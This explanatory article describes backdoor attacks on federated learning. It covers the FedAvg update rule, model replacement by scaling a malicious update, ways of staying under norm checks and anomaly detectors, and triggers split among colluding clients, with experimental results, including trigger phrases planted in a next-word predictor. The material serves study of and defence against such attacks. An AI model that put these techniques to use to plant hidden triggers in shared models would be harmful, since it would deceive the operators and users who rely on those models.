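# Backdoor attacks in federated and distributed learning

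## How federated learning works and how a backdoor enters it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate parties, without collecting the data in one place. Each party, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only its update, which is the difference between its trained copy and the model it received. A central server combines the updates into a new shared model, the global model, and the cycle repeats. The server never receives the data and usually cannot check how a client produced its update, so a dishonest client can train hidden behaviour into its copy. In a backdoor attack, the attacker does this so that the global model works normally on ordinary inputs but gives an output of the attacker's choosing on inputs with a particular feature.

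McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) at Google introduced the term "federated learning" and its standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is good training material for keyboards and photo apps but is also private. Google later used the method for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, and Apple used it for its QuickType keyboard and Siri's speech recognition. Other groups have built systems that train on the medical records of several hospitals or the transactions of several banks. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lists these uses and describes Google's new production system for Gboard, which departs from the original design. Phones upload encrypted training data, and the training runs on server hardware that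 shields the data from its operator. Because phones no longer compute updates, an attacker has no update to manipulate, though bad training data could presumably still get in. Nearly all the research on backdoors concerns the older arrangement, in which clients do the training.

### One training round

Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, break a typical round into five steps:

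1. The server samples some clients from those currently eligible. A phone might qualify only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The sampled clients download the global model and a training program.
3. Each client runs the program on its own data. Usually this means stochastic gradient descent: the program takes a small batch of examples, shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error on them, and moves on to the next batch.
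4. The clients return their updates, and the server may drop stragglers. Some systems add secure aggregation here, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates.
5. The server applies the combined update to the global model.

On phones, a round typically involves 50 to 5,000 devices, and a model needs 500 to 10,000 rounds, spread over one to ten days.

The standard rule for steps 4 and 5 is federated averaging, or FedAvg. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, write it in a form that suits the analysis of attacks:

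$$G^{t+1} = G^t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(L_i^{t+1} - G^t\right)$$

Here $G^t$ is the global model at the start of round $t$, $n$ is the total number of clients, and $m$ is the number the server samples that round. $L_i^{t+1}$ is client $i$'s local model after training, so the term in brackets is that client's update. The server learning rate $\eta$ sets how far the global model moves. If $\eta = n/m$, the factor in front of the sum becomes $1/m$ and the new global model is the average of the $m$ local models. A smaller $\eta$ moves the global model only part of the way. In the image experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, $n = 100$, $m = 10$ and $\eta = 1$, so each update has a weight of 1/100 and each round moves the global model a tenth of the way towards the average of the ten local models.

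McMahan and colleagues originally weighted each client by the number of examples it holds. Security researchers often drop the weights because a malicious client could overstate the size of its data set to gain influence. FedAvg, in one version or the other, is close to universal. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed fourteen federated-learning platforms from industry and academia, and all fourteen offer it.

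FedAvg grew out of synchronous distributed gradient descent, the usual way to spread training over the machines of a data centre. In that method, every worker computes one gradient at the current model, the server averages the gradients and takes one step, and the workers start again from the updated model. FedAvg is equivalent to this if each client takes just one step on its full data, but it also lets clients take many steps between rounds. A client with $n_k$ examples that makes $E$ passes over them in batches of size $B$ takes $E n_k / B$ steps before reporting to the server. McMahan and colleagues found that the extra local steps cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100, which matters a great deal when the clients are phones on slow connections.

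Averaging whole models does not always work. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random parameters, the result was bad, but when the networks had started from the same parameters, the average did better on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg relies on the second case, since every client begins the round from the same $G^t$. This design affects security because the server receives the end product of each client's long private computation, whereas a data-centre operator runs the workers itself and can shuffle or inspect all the data.

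### Phones, institutions and uneven data

Federated learning covers two different situations. In cross-device training, the clients are phones or other consumer devices, and Avent and colleagues put their number at up to $10^{10}$. Each device will probably take part at most once, and 5% or more of the devices in a round can be expected to drop out. In cross-silo training, the clients are between 2 and 100 organisations, such as hospitals or banks, which are almost always available and mostly take part in every round. An attacker who controls one client can therefore supply a much larger share of the updates in cross-silo training. One hospital out of ten supplies a tenth of the updates in every round, while one phone out of a hundred million may supply a thousandth of the updates in a single round.

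In both situations the clients' data sets differ from one another. Statisticians call data IID (independent and identically distributed) when every sample comes independently from the same distribution, and federated data are typically non-IID. Avent and colleagues list several ways this happens:

- The inputs differ: people write the same word with different slants and stroke widths.
- The labels differ: photographs of kangaroos come from Australia or from zoos.
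- One label can cover different inputs, as with parked cars that are under snow in only some regions.
- One input can call for different labels, as when two people would finish the same sentence differently.
- Some clients simply hold far more data than others.

Researchers usually simulate uneven data across clients by splitting an ordinary data set into shares drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. The smaller the distribution's parameter $\alpha$, the more each client's examples concentrate in a few classes.

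Non-IID data help the attacker because honest updates vary so much that a malicious one is hard to pick out. Honest clients with small, unusual data sets produce local models that overfit, perform poorly on their own and differ widely from one another. Averaging evens out these differences, and learning from such varied clients is a large part of the reason to use federated learning. A server that rejected every unusual update would lose that benefit.

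### Backdoors and triggers

A trigger is the feature of an input that activates the backdoor. Two numbers measure how well an attack has worked. Main-task accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, which the attacker wants to leave unchanged. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026), a systematic review of backdoors that several clients plant together, defines this rate for classifiers as the probability that $f(x \oplus g) = y^*$ over test inputs whose true label is not $y^*$, where $f$ is the model, $y^*$ is the target label and $x \oplus g$ is the input $x$ with trigger $g$ applied.

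Excluding images that already belong to the target class matters because counting them can make a failed attack look partly successful. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried to make a model label any image with a certain pixel pattern as a bird, using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Simple poisoning of the training data failed completely, but the measured backdoor accuracy was still 10% because a tenth of the images are birds.

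That pixel pattern is the older kind of trigger. The attacker adds a small patch or alters a few pixels, first in the training images to plant the backdoor and later in any image the model is meant to misclassify. A semantic trigger is a feature already present in the scene or text. Bagdasaryan and colleagues made a classifier label cars with racing stripes as birds, and did the same with green cars and with cars in front of a vertically striped wall. They also made a next-word predictor complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". The attacker does not need to alter the input when the model is in use, so ordinary users' photographs and sentences can activate a semantic backdoor. An attacker who wants to control when the backdoor activates can choose a feature that does not occur by chance, such as an unusual hat.

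Bagdasaryan and colleagues consider pixel patterns strictly weaker than adversarial examples, which are inputs altered just enough to fool an unpoisoned model. Anyone able to edit the input at test time could use an adversarial example and skip the poisoning. The argument is fair, but a fixed patch that works on every image is convenient, and most later papers still test with patches. Patches also make success rates easier to measure, because a researcher can add one to every image in a test set. The success rates for the car backdoors, by contrast, come from 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of only three held-out photographs.

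Backdoors are one kind of poisoning attack. Many other poisoning attacks aim only to ruin the model, and the literature calls these untargeted or Byzantine attacks. In computer security terms, Chen and colleagues describe Byzantine attacks as damaging a system's availability and backdoors as damaging its integrity. An operator can detect a ruined model with any accuracy test, but a well-made backdoor leaves main-task accuracy intact, so neither the global accuracy nor the accuracy on each client's data may reveal it. Avent and colleagues point out that a targeted attack becomes untargeted if the trigger feature occurs in every test input.

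### What the attacker controls

The typical attacker has taken over one or more clients, for instance through malware on a phone. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume that it controls the local data and the training procedure, including the learning rate and the number of passes. They assume it can alter the finished parameters before sending them and change its approach from one round to the next. The attacker can also inspect the global model, because the server sends a copy to each client it samples. An attacker with several clients can coordinate them.

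The attacker controls very little outside its compromised clients. Honest clients train as instructed on data that the attacker cannot touch, and the server applies its aggregation rule faithfully. In the cross-device case, the attacker also cannot choose when the server samples the compromised clients. Researchers mostly set aside the case of a malicious server, which could plant any backdoor without needing to control clients.

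Attacks differ in how much of this power they use. In data poisoning, the attacker changes only its clients' training data, for example by adding a trigger to some images and relabelling them, and lets the normal training program run. In model poisoning, the attacker can also manipulate the training or the update. Since poisoned data affect the server only through the update they produce, data poisoning is a special case of model poisoning. Avent and colleagues conjecture that model poisoning is provably stronger, but knew of no formal result. However, data poisoning requires less access. Someone who can influence what a device records may be unable to rewrite its software, so many more clients could be open to data poisoning.

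### Why averaging dilutes poisoned data

Suppose one sampled client trains on a mixture of clean and backdoored examples and produces a local model $X$ in which the backdoor works perfectly. Its contribution to the next global model is $\frac{\eta}{n}(X - G^t)$. With the image settings above, this moves the global model one hundredth of the way from $G^t$ to $X$. Even with $\eta = n/m$, it would move only one tenth of the way. The other nine updates in the round contain no backdoor, and such a small shift will often leave the output on triggered inputs unchanged. Honest training in the following rounds then weakens any backdoor that remains. The attacker therefore needs the server to sample its clients repeatedly, and even then progress is slow.

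Bagdasaryan and colleagues also found that data poisoning failed to introduce the backdoor at all when the server sampled a single malicious client in a single round. For an attacker with many clients, they compared data poisoning with model replacement, a form of model poisoning in which the client scales up its update to survive the averaging. On CIFAR-10, data poisoning needed 20% of the clients to match what model replacement achieved with 1%. On word prediction with about 80,000 clients, model replacement reached 50% backdoor accuracy with 8 of them. According to the paper's introduction, data poisoning needed 400 clients to match this, but the results section gives 2.5% of participants, which would be about 2,000. By either figure, data poisoning needed at least 50 times as many clients. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of federated learning, also cites quantitative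 work in which aggregation diluted the effect of mislabelled training data until the attack was largely ineffective.

How well the dilution protects a system depends on how many clients are malicious and how long they stay, and researchers have made very different assumptions about both. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares attacks and defences under common conditions. The attacker controls 10% of all clients, the server samples clients at random, and a malicious client attacks whenever it is sampled. On CIFAR-10, with 10 of 100 clients sampled per round, that means one malicious client per round on average and none in about a third of rounds. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters split by writer, the server samples 30 of 3,550 clients. The artificial splits use a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, and each malicious client has its own data. The attack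 begins once the global model has converged (after 2,000 rounds on CIFAR-10) and lasts 300 rounds, during which malicious clients poison 20 of the 64 examples in every batch. Training then continues for 300 clean rounds. In the text tasks, the attack and the clean training last 200 rounds each, and malicious clients poison every example. The server has access to individual updates but has no clean data of its own. The main metric is the attack success rate averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack, and a backdoor's lifespan is the number of rounds after the attack during which success stays above 50%. *BackFed* measures main-task accuracy under each defence in separate runs without an attacker. Its server learning rate multiplies the average of the updates, so a value of 1 in its results corresponds to $\eta = n/m$ in the formula above.

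Plain data poisoning does work under these conditions. With a fixed pixel pattern, no scaling and ordinary FedAvg, Dao and colleagues recorded an attack success rate of 58.2% on CIFAR-10 and 65.2% on FEMNIST. An attacker with a tenth of the clients and 300 rounds can succeed even when averaging removes most of each update.

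## Scaling up one client's update to replace the global model

An attacker whose only client takes part in a single round cannot repeat its update over many rounds, but it can cancel the effect of averaging. The server multiplies every update by the same small fraction, so the attacker can multiply its own update by the inverse of that fraction before sending it. The next global model is then almost identical to the model the attacker trained. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this attack model replacement.

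### The derivation

The attacker first trains $X$, a model that does the ordinary task well and also contains the backdoor. It wants the next global model $G^{t+1}$ to equal $X$. Putting $X$ on the left of the FedAvg formula, giving the attacker's client the number $m$ and solving for the model it has to submit yields

$$\tilde L_m^{t+1} = \frac{n}{\eta}X - \left(\frac{n}{\eta}-1\right)G^t - \sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\left(L_i^{t+1}-G^t\right)$$

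The attacker cannot see the last sum, which contains the honest clients' updates from the same round. Near convergence it can ignore them. Early in training, honest clients all learn the same common patterns and push the model in similar directions. Later, their updates mostly reflect the peculiarities of their own data, point in different directions and roughly cancel. Without the sum, the formula becomes

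$$\tilde L_m^{t+1} \approx G^t + \gamma\,(X - G^t), \qquad \gamma = \frac{n}{\eta}$$

Substituting this submission into FedAvg gives a new global model equal to $X$ plus $\frac{\eta}{n}$ times the sum of the honest updates. The second term is the error from the approximation, and it equals the step the honest clients would have caused without an attack. Near convergence this step is small, so the model stays close to $X$. Early in training it can be large enough to move the model away from $X$ and lose the backdoor.

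For example, let $n = 100$ and $\eta = 1$, so that $\gamma = 100$. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the global model and 0.53 in the attacker's model. The attacker submits $0.50 + 100 \times 0.03 = 3.50$. The server subtracts the old value to get 3.00, multiplies this by 1/100, and adds the resulting 0.03 to the old value, so the new global value is 0.53. If the honest clients' changes to this weight add up to 0.02, they shift the result by only 0.0002.

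With a different $\gamma$, the global model moves a fraction $\gamma\eta/n$ of the way from $G^t$ to $X$:

| Scaling factor γ | Submitted value | New global value | Share of the way to X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no scaling) | 0.53 | 0.5003 | 1% |
| 50 | 2.00 | 0.515 | 50% |
| 80 | 2.90 | 0.524 | 80% |
| 100 | 3.50 | 0.530 | 100% |
| 200 | 6.50 | 0.560 | 200% |

A network's behaviour need not change in proportion to its weights. In a word-prediction test with $n/\eta = 100$, Bagdasaryan and colleagues reached 100% backdoor accuracy at $\gamma = 100$, but accuracy was already high at smaller factors, and much larger ones did not ruin the global model. A smaller factor also gives a shorter update and a model that does better on the main task, which helps if the server tests submissions. Smaller factors worked less well in a small experiment in *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated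 Learning Systems* (2020), where one of ten clients tried to make a digit classifier read 4 as 7. Factors below ten introduced the backdoor, but it became strong only at ten or above.

If the attacker doesn't know $n$ or $\eta$, it can raise $\gamma$ from round to round and test the backdoor on each global model it receives. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) shows that if the server weights clients by the size of their data sets, the right factor is the total number of examples held by all clients in the round, divided by $\eta$ times the number held by the attacker. Several malicious clients in one round can split the scaled update so that their parts add up to one replacement.

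The assumption that honest updates cancel does not always hold. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* that the updates did not cancel during training. Instead of the full scaling factor, the researchers used one between 1 and the number of clients, and needed a larger factor when the clients' data were more alike. Kim, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* that the assumption also fails when an attack continues over many rounds, because honest clients keep pushing the model back. They added a second multiplier, below 1, to make the replacement gradual.

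### Keeping the update from looking abnormal

A server that can inspect individual updates might reject a heavily scaled one. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe two ways to avoid this, depending on what the server checks.

In constrain-and-scale, the attacker adds a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

$$\mathcal{L}_{model} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{class} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{ano}$$

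$\mathcal{L}_{class}$ measures errors on a mixture of ordinary and backdoored examples, so it covers both tasks. $\mathcal{L}_{ano}$ measures how abnormal the model would look to the server, for instance by its distance from the current global model. Lowering $\alpha$ puts more weight on concealment and less on accuracy. After training, the attacker scales the update as before. The method assumes that the attacker knows how the server detects anomalies. This is a standard assumption in security research, though a real attacker might have to guess.

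Train-and-scale is simpler and suits a server that checks only the length of an update, meaning the Euclidean norm of all its parameter changes taken together. The attacker trains $X$ without any penalty and then scales only up to the largest length $S$ that the server accepts:

$$\gamma = \frac{S}{\lVert X - G^t\rVert_2}$$

If the unscaled update has length 0.4 and the server accepts lengths up to 20, the attacker can scale the update by at most $\gamma = 50$. In the example above, that moves the global model halfway to $X$. Halving the unscaled length to 0.2 would allow the full factor of 100, so the attacker gains a lot from finding a backdoored model close to the current global model.

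Train-and-scale worked better than constrain-and-scale against simple checks on the size of the weights. Bagdasaryan and colleagues attribute this to the unconstrained training, which enlarges the weights that matter most for the backdoor, so less scaling is needed. Constrain-and-scale gave higher backdoor accuracy against more elaborate detectors.

### Experiments on images and text

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested model replacement on image classification with CIFAR-10 and on next-word prediction with Reddit posts. They treated each Reddit user with 150 to 500 posts in November 2017 as one client.

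| | CIFAR-10 | Reddit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clients | 100 | 83,293 |
| Clients sampled per round | 10 | 100 |
| Model | ResNet-18, 2.7 million parameters | two-layer LSTM, 10 million parameters |
| Honest local training | 2 passes, learning rate 0.1 | 2 passes, learning rate 20 |
| Attacker's local training | 6 passes, starting at 0.05 | 10 passes, starting at 2 |
| Server learning rate η | 1 | 800 |
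| Scaling factor γ | 100 | about 100 |

For the car backdoors, the attacker had all the CIFAR-10 images with the chosen feature except three kept for testing: 27 green cars, 18 cars with racing stripes or 9 cars in front of a striped wall. The attacker put 20 of these images in each batch of 64 and filled the rest with ordinary images, so that the model would learn to tell the two apart. Honest clients had no images with the feature, which made the attack easier. Bagdasaryan and colleagues report that the attack also works when honest clients have similar images, but the global model then loses the backdoor faster.

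In the text task, the attacker replaced the end of each training sequence with the trigger sentence, so the trigger appeared in many contexts. The attacker computed the loss only at the last word, instead of at every word as in ordinary training. This taught the model little besides the new completion and kept $X$ close to the global model.

In the single-shot attack, one malicious client took part in one round, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues tracked the global model for the next 95 rounds. Backdoor accuracy rose at once to almost 100% and then gradually declined, while main-task accuracy did not change. The striped-wall backdoor worked better than the green-car backdoor, perhaps because green cars resemble the honest clients' images more closely, so honest updates overwrite that backdoor sooner.

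The repeated-attack test varied the share of malicious clients and averaged backdoor accuracy over 100 rounds. This test is the source of the earlier comparison between scaled updates from 1% of clients and data poisoning by 20% on images, and between 0.01% and 2.5% on text. In the text task, the server would sample one of the attacker's eight clients roughly once in a hundred rounds at 0.01%, and two or three malicious clients in every round at 2.5%. One well-scaled update therefore did about as much as 250 ordinary poisoned ones. Both attacks reached 50% backdoor accuracy on text, which is high given that the model's accuracy on ordinary text is only about 20%.

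With $n$ and $\eta$ fixed, $\gamma$ does not depend on the number of clients sampled per round, so adding honest clients to a round does not weaken the attack. Data poisoning, by contrast, became much weaker as rounds grew larger.

A single update can also carry several backdoors. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained one model on ten trigger sentences, including "search online using Bing" and "buy new phone from Google", until it completed each correctly at least 95% of the time. Immediately after replacement, the global model had at least 90% accuracy on each of the ten, and its main-task accuracy fell by less than 1%. Training took longer than for a single backdoor, and the update had a larger norm.

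The pixel-pattern backdoor worked too, but it needed far more data. To stop the model from classifying nearly everything as a bird, the attacker had to train on 20,000 ordinary images, which is 40% of the CIFAR-10 training set and about thirty times the 640 that other clients had. An attacker who has taken over one phone would need another source for so many suitable images.

Later experiments confirm that undefended averaging is vulnerable to this attack. Dao and colleagues ran a single-shot version in which a tenth of the clients were malicious, whereas the original test used only one malicious participant. The attack success rate was 99.4% on CIFAR-10 and 87.6% on handwritten characters. In their text tasks, repeated model replacement kept success above 95%, but the accuracy of their tweet classifier dropped noticeably, by more than 3%, when the attack began and recovered only gradually.

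The derivation does not require $X$ to contain a conventional backdoor. Kim and colleagues used one client to replace a model that had been hardened against adversarial examples with an unhardened one. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on adversarial examples fell from 42.7% to 0.4%, while accuracy on ordinary images rose from 80.5% to 85.0%. In this first test they gave the attacker an unhardened model, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. They then showed that a few colluding clients could produce one by retraining the hardened model.

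Other results are less favourable to the attacker. Sun and colleagues gave honest clients correctly labelled examples of the inputs under attack. They used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, sampled 30 clients per round and tried to make the model read the sevens of 30 chosen writers as ones. Even without a defence, the attack's success depended heavily on the share of malicious clients and deteriorated once that share fell below 1%. Honest clients with correctly labelled examples can repair the model after each attack, which those in the CIFAR-10 experiments could not do because they had no such images. *Curse or Redemption?* (2021), which studies how uneven data affect such attacks, found that scaling by 5 or 10 raised the attack success rate only slightly and lowered the model's accuracy.

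### Explicit boosting and alternating minimisation

Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) developed a closely related attack in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*. Their attacker controls one client and wants the global model to misclassify one specific image, or a handful, with high confidence. The attack creates no trigger that would work on other inputs. Most of their experiments use Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing and shoes, split evenly among ten clients that all take part in every round. The attacker wants the model to label one image of a sandal as a sneaker.

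In explicit boosting, the malicious client trains on the target image, a sandal, with the wrong label and multiplies the resulting update by $\lambda = 1/\alpha_m$, where $\alpha_m$ is the client's weight in the average. With ten equal clients, $\lambda = 10$, the same factor that model replacement would use for a plain average of ten. The global model's confidence in the wrong label rose from 0.63 in round 2 to 0.93 in round 3 and 0.99 in round 4, and the model still converged to good accuracy on other images. Without boosting, even 1,000 mislabelled copies of the sandal in the client's training data had no effect. Bhagoji and colleagues also tried having the optimiser find an update large enough to survive averaging, without a preset factor. This succeeded in only 4 of 10 rounds and took about four times as long as an honest client's training.

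The attack was then tested against a server that checks updates in two ways. The server applies each update alone to the global model and measures accuracy on validation data, and it compares the distances between updates. Explicit boosting, which scales up the attacker's update, failed the accuracy check in every round because the resulting model never came within 10% of the global model's accuracy. A stealthier version added two terms to the attacker's loss, one for errors on the client's own clean data and one for distance from the honest clients' average update in the previous round. It boosted only the part of the loss that concerned the target image, and it passed the accuracy check in 10 of 15 rounds.

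To pass more often, they separated the two aims in a method called alternating minimisation. In each pass, the malicious client does the following:

1. It trains briefly towards the wrong label on the target image.
2. It multiplies the change from that training by $\lambda$ and adds it to its local model.
3. From there, it trains on the stealth terms, with ten steps for every step spent on the target.

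The resulting updates had near-normal accuracy, and their distances from honest updates overlapped with distances among honest updates. The attack took a little longer to work. Bhagoji and colleagues describe confidence as high from round 2, but their table gives 0.17 for that round, 0.34 for round 3 and 0.88 for round 4.

The attacker could speed this up by estimating the honest updates, whose sum model replacement treats as zero. Bhagoji and colleagues assumed that the other clients would repeat their previous combined update, and started the malicious training from the weights that would result. In round 3, this raised confidence under alternating minimisation from 0.34 to 0.89. Subtracting the estimate from the finished update, as the exact formula for model replacement might suggest, was ineffective and disturbed convergence.

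The added stealth terms also protected the main task. On the Adult Census data, where a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, explicit boosting cut accuracy from 84.8% to about 80%. Alternating minimisation kept it at 84%, and the model's confidence in the wrong answer was about 0.7. With ten target images on Fashion-MNIST, explicit boosting again damaged the global model, but alternating minimisation did not.

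### The dispute over the attacker's learning rate

Each group criticises the other's method. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe boosting as a raised learning rate on the backdoor examples. They argue that the rate should be lowered, because a high rate causes catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses one skill while it learns another. They conclude that a boosting attacker must take part in every round for the backdoor to persist, and add that the method does not converge for large networks. Bhagoji and colleagues object that model replacement scales up the whole update, including the part learned from clean data, and is ineffective before the model has converged.

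Describing boosting as a higher learning rate is only partly right. For a single gradient step, multiplying the update by ten is the same as multiplying the learning rate by ten. But explicit boosting, like model replacement, multiplies the update after several steps of training. The description fits alternating minimisation better, because each boosted change becomes the starting point for further training.

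When the attacker trained at a low learning rate in the CIFAR-10 experiments, backdoor accuracy dropped soon after the attack and then rose again. Bagdasaryan and colleagues explain that slow training produces a backdoored model very close to the old global model, where most neighbouring models lack the backdoor. Honest clients train at a higher rate and quickly move the global model away from that spot, although later rounds tend to bring it back to a backdoored region. A higher rate for the attacker would prevent the drop, but could produce an update that looks abnormal.

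Neither paper compares the two attacks under the same conditions, and much of the disagreement arises because they assume different attackers. In the 2019 conference version, Bhagoji and colleagues state that they aim to cause the error while the model is still far from convergence. A client that takes part in every round can restore whatever later training erases. Bagdasaryan and colleagues want one round to be enough. When Bhagoji and colleagues moved to 100 clients with ten sampled per round, the backdoor was missing after some of the rounds with only honest clients, which supports the criticism that boosting depends on frequent participation, although the backdoor was still present at the end of training. Bagdasaryan and colleagues maintain that replacement works in any round, but they found that backdoors planted very early soon fade. A client that expects to take part only once therefore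 has good reason to wait for convergence and train slowly, while one that takes part in every round can boost from the start.

### The length of a scaled update

Scaling by 100 makes an update 100 times as long. In the single-weight example, the attacker wanted a change of 0.03 and had to submit 3.00. The attacker can shorten the update somewhat by choosing different words. With $\gamma = 80$, the update for "pasta from Astoria is delicious" had a length of 53.3. Replacing "is" with the rarer "tastes" reduced it to 26.7, while replacing "delicious" with the rarer "palatable" raised it to 89.5. An unusual trigger with a common completion requires the smallest change to the model.

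Sun and colleagues conclude that a server can ignore or shrink any update above a set length. In the single-shot test by Dao and colleagues, such a bound cut the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 99.4% to 0.0%. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2023), a survey, calls straight scaling naive against servers that clip or otherwise restrict updates. Researchers still design defences against it. *CARVY-FL* (2026), a proposal based on voting, takes a backdoor combined with model replacement as its primary threat. Scaling remains a concern partly because secure aggregation, in its basic form, prevents the server from measuring individual updates. If the server enforces a bound, an attacker who knows it can switch to train-and-scale. But if the bound keeps $\gamma$ well below $n/\eta$, each update moves the global model only part of the way to $X$, and the attacker may again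 need more clients or more rounds.

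## Splitting a trigger among colluding clients

An attacker who controls several clients can split a trigger among them, so that each client trains only on its own piece. The attacker then combines the pieces in an input to make the finished model misclassify it. *DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) introduced this distributed backdoor attack (DBA) and reported that it produced stronger and longer-lasting backdoors than a single attacker using the whole trigger, and got past defences more easily. Researchers have since built many variants of DBA and use it as a standard test for defences. However, the split attack used more clients than the single attacker in the original comparison, and researchers who ran later experiments attributed most of its advantage to those extra clients.

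### How DBA works

In the image experiments, the full trigger consists of four white bars in the top-left corner, in two rows of two. On CIFAR-10, each bar is six pixels wide and one pixel high, with gaps of three pixels. Each of four malicious clients adds one bar to 5 of the 64 images in every training batch and relabels those images as birds. No client trains on an image with all four bars. Xie and colleagues also tried the attack on 1.8 million loan records, divided among 51 clients by US state. Three attackers each altered two of the 91 columns, setting them slightly above their usual maximum, and taught the model to predict a particular loan status.

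For comparison, one client trained on the full trigger. Xie and colleagues kept the total number of trigger pixels about equal: each DBA client marked as many images as the single attacker did, but with only a quarter of the pixels in each. They used two schedules:

- In the repeated attack, every malicious client took part in every round, and randomly chosen honest clients filled the remaining places, up to ten.
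- In the single-shot attack, each malicious client submitted one scaled update. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the four DBA clients did this in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18, and the single attacker did it in round 18. With a scaling factor of 100, any one of these updates could replace the global model.

The DBA clients took turns because several full replacements in one round add up and push the model far past its target. When all of them submitted scaled updates at once, main-task accuracy collapsed.

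In the repeated attack, DBA had the higher success rate on all four data sets. In the single-shot attack, both methods worked well at first, but DBA's success rate fell more slowly. On MNIST, it was still 89% after 50 rounds, compared with 21% for the single attacker. The full trigger also worked better than any single piece, although no client had trained on it.

Xie and colleagues then ran the repeated attack against two aggregation rules. RFA replaces the average with an approximate geometric median, which limits the influence of updates far from the rest. FoolsGold lowers the weight of clients whose updates keep resembling one another. DBA did better than the single attacker against both. Under FoolsGold on MNIST, its attack success rate reached 91.55% by round 30, compared with 2.91% for the single attacker. Under RFA, each DBA client's update lay closer to the median than the single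 attacker's did. DBA did better against FoolsGold because it had four clients. On CIFAR-10, FoolsGold gave three of them less weight than the single attacker, but the four weights added up to 1.82, compared with the single attacker's 0.79.

The comparison gave the two attacks equal pixel counts, but DBA had more resources throughout. In the repeated image attack, DBA supplied four of the ten updates in each round, and the single attacker supplied one. In the single-shot attack, DBA replaced the global model four times and the single attacker replaced it once.

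An appendix to the paper reports a more evenly matched comparison, in which the single attacker also injected several times but poisoned a correspondingly smaller share of each batch. DBA did better on the loan records and MNIST, while the single attacker did better on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a larger set of colour photographs. When the researchers reduced the amount of training data instead of the share of poisoned examples, DBA lasted longer on all three image sets. They considered the first test not entirely fair to DBA, because the same client could attack several times. But that test also put the single attacker at a disadvantage, since on CIFAR-10 it had only a quarter as many poisoned images per batch as each DBA client.

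### Overlapping pieces

If the server never samples one of the DBA clients, the global model never learns that client's piece of the trigger. Later attacks reduce this risk by giving several clients the same piece.

In the full combination backdoor attack (FCBA), which Liu, Zhang and colleagues proposed in *Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024), each malicious client holds a different combination of trigger pieces. Four pieces give 14 combinations (four single pieces, six pairs and four triples), so the attack needs 14 malicious clients. Each piece appears in seven combinations. In general, $k$ pieces give $2^k - 2$ combinations, because the attack leaves out the empty set and the full trigger. Liu and colleagues argue that the global model learns from these combinations how the pieces relate to each other, and that this more complete pattern better withstands updates from honest clients.

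They used only the single-shot schedule, because they considered it unrealistic for the server to select the attackers in every round. FCBA kept its success much longer than DBA on two of the three data sets:

| Data set | FCBA after 120 rounds | DBA after 120 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 99.5% | 64.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 57.8% | 1.0% |

Liu and colleagues again tried to match the number of poisoned pixels, but the usual DBA attack has four clients and FCBA has 14, so we cannot tell from the results how much of the gain comes from the combinations and how much from the ten additional scaled updates.

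Yang and colleagues (2025) took their idea from secret sharing, a cryptographic technique that divides a secret among several holders so that any large enough group can recover it. As Lian and colleagues describe the attack, the pieces of the trigger form a circle and each client receives several neighbouring ones. With $n$ clients, $n$ pieces and $m$ pieces per client, every piece has $m$ holders, so any $n-m+1$ clients together cover the full trigger. If four clients hold two neighbouring pieces each, any three of them are enough. The attack can therefore still work if a client is absent or refuses to cooperate. Yang and colleagues matched the size of the trigger in their comparison with DBA, but the numbers of attackers again differed, this time in DBA's favour. DBA had 12 clients against 7 on two data sets, and 16 against 9 on the third. They did not measure how long the backdoor lasted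 after the attack stopped.

### Separating the split from the number of attackers

Isolating the effect of splitting the trigger requires a comparison with the same number of clients each using the full trigger. Lian and colleagues found no such comparison in the 19 attack studies they reviewed, so they ran it themselves, using the same clients, data and sampling order for each attack. Their experiments comprise 875 training runs, including variants and tests of defences.

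In the main setting, the server samples ten of 100 clients per round, and up to four clients are malicious. The attack lasts 200 rounds, followed by 100 rounds with only honest clients. The attackers do not scale their updates. Since the server picks each client in about a tenth of the rounds, one attacker submits roughly 20 malicious updates and four attackers submit roughly 80. The four attackers also poison the same images whether they use the full trigger or pieces of it. These are the average success rates of the full trigger on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network, where the pixel counts are relative to four clients with the full trigger:

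| Attack | Trigger pixels | End of attack | 100 rounds later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One client, full trigger | 1/4 | 51.5% | 17.2% |
| Four clients, full trigger | 1 | 87.0% | 53.2% |
| Four clients, one piece each | 1/4 | 86.4% | 43.6% |
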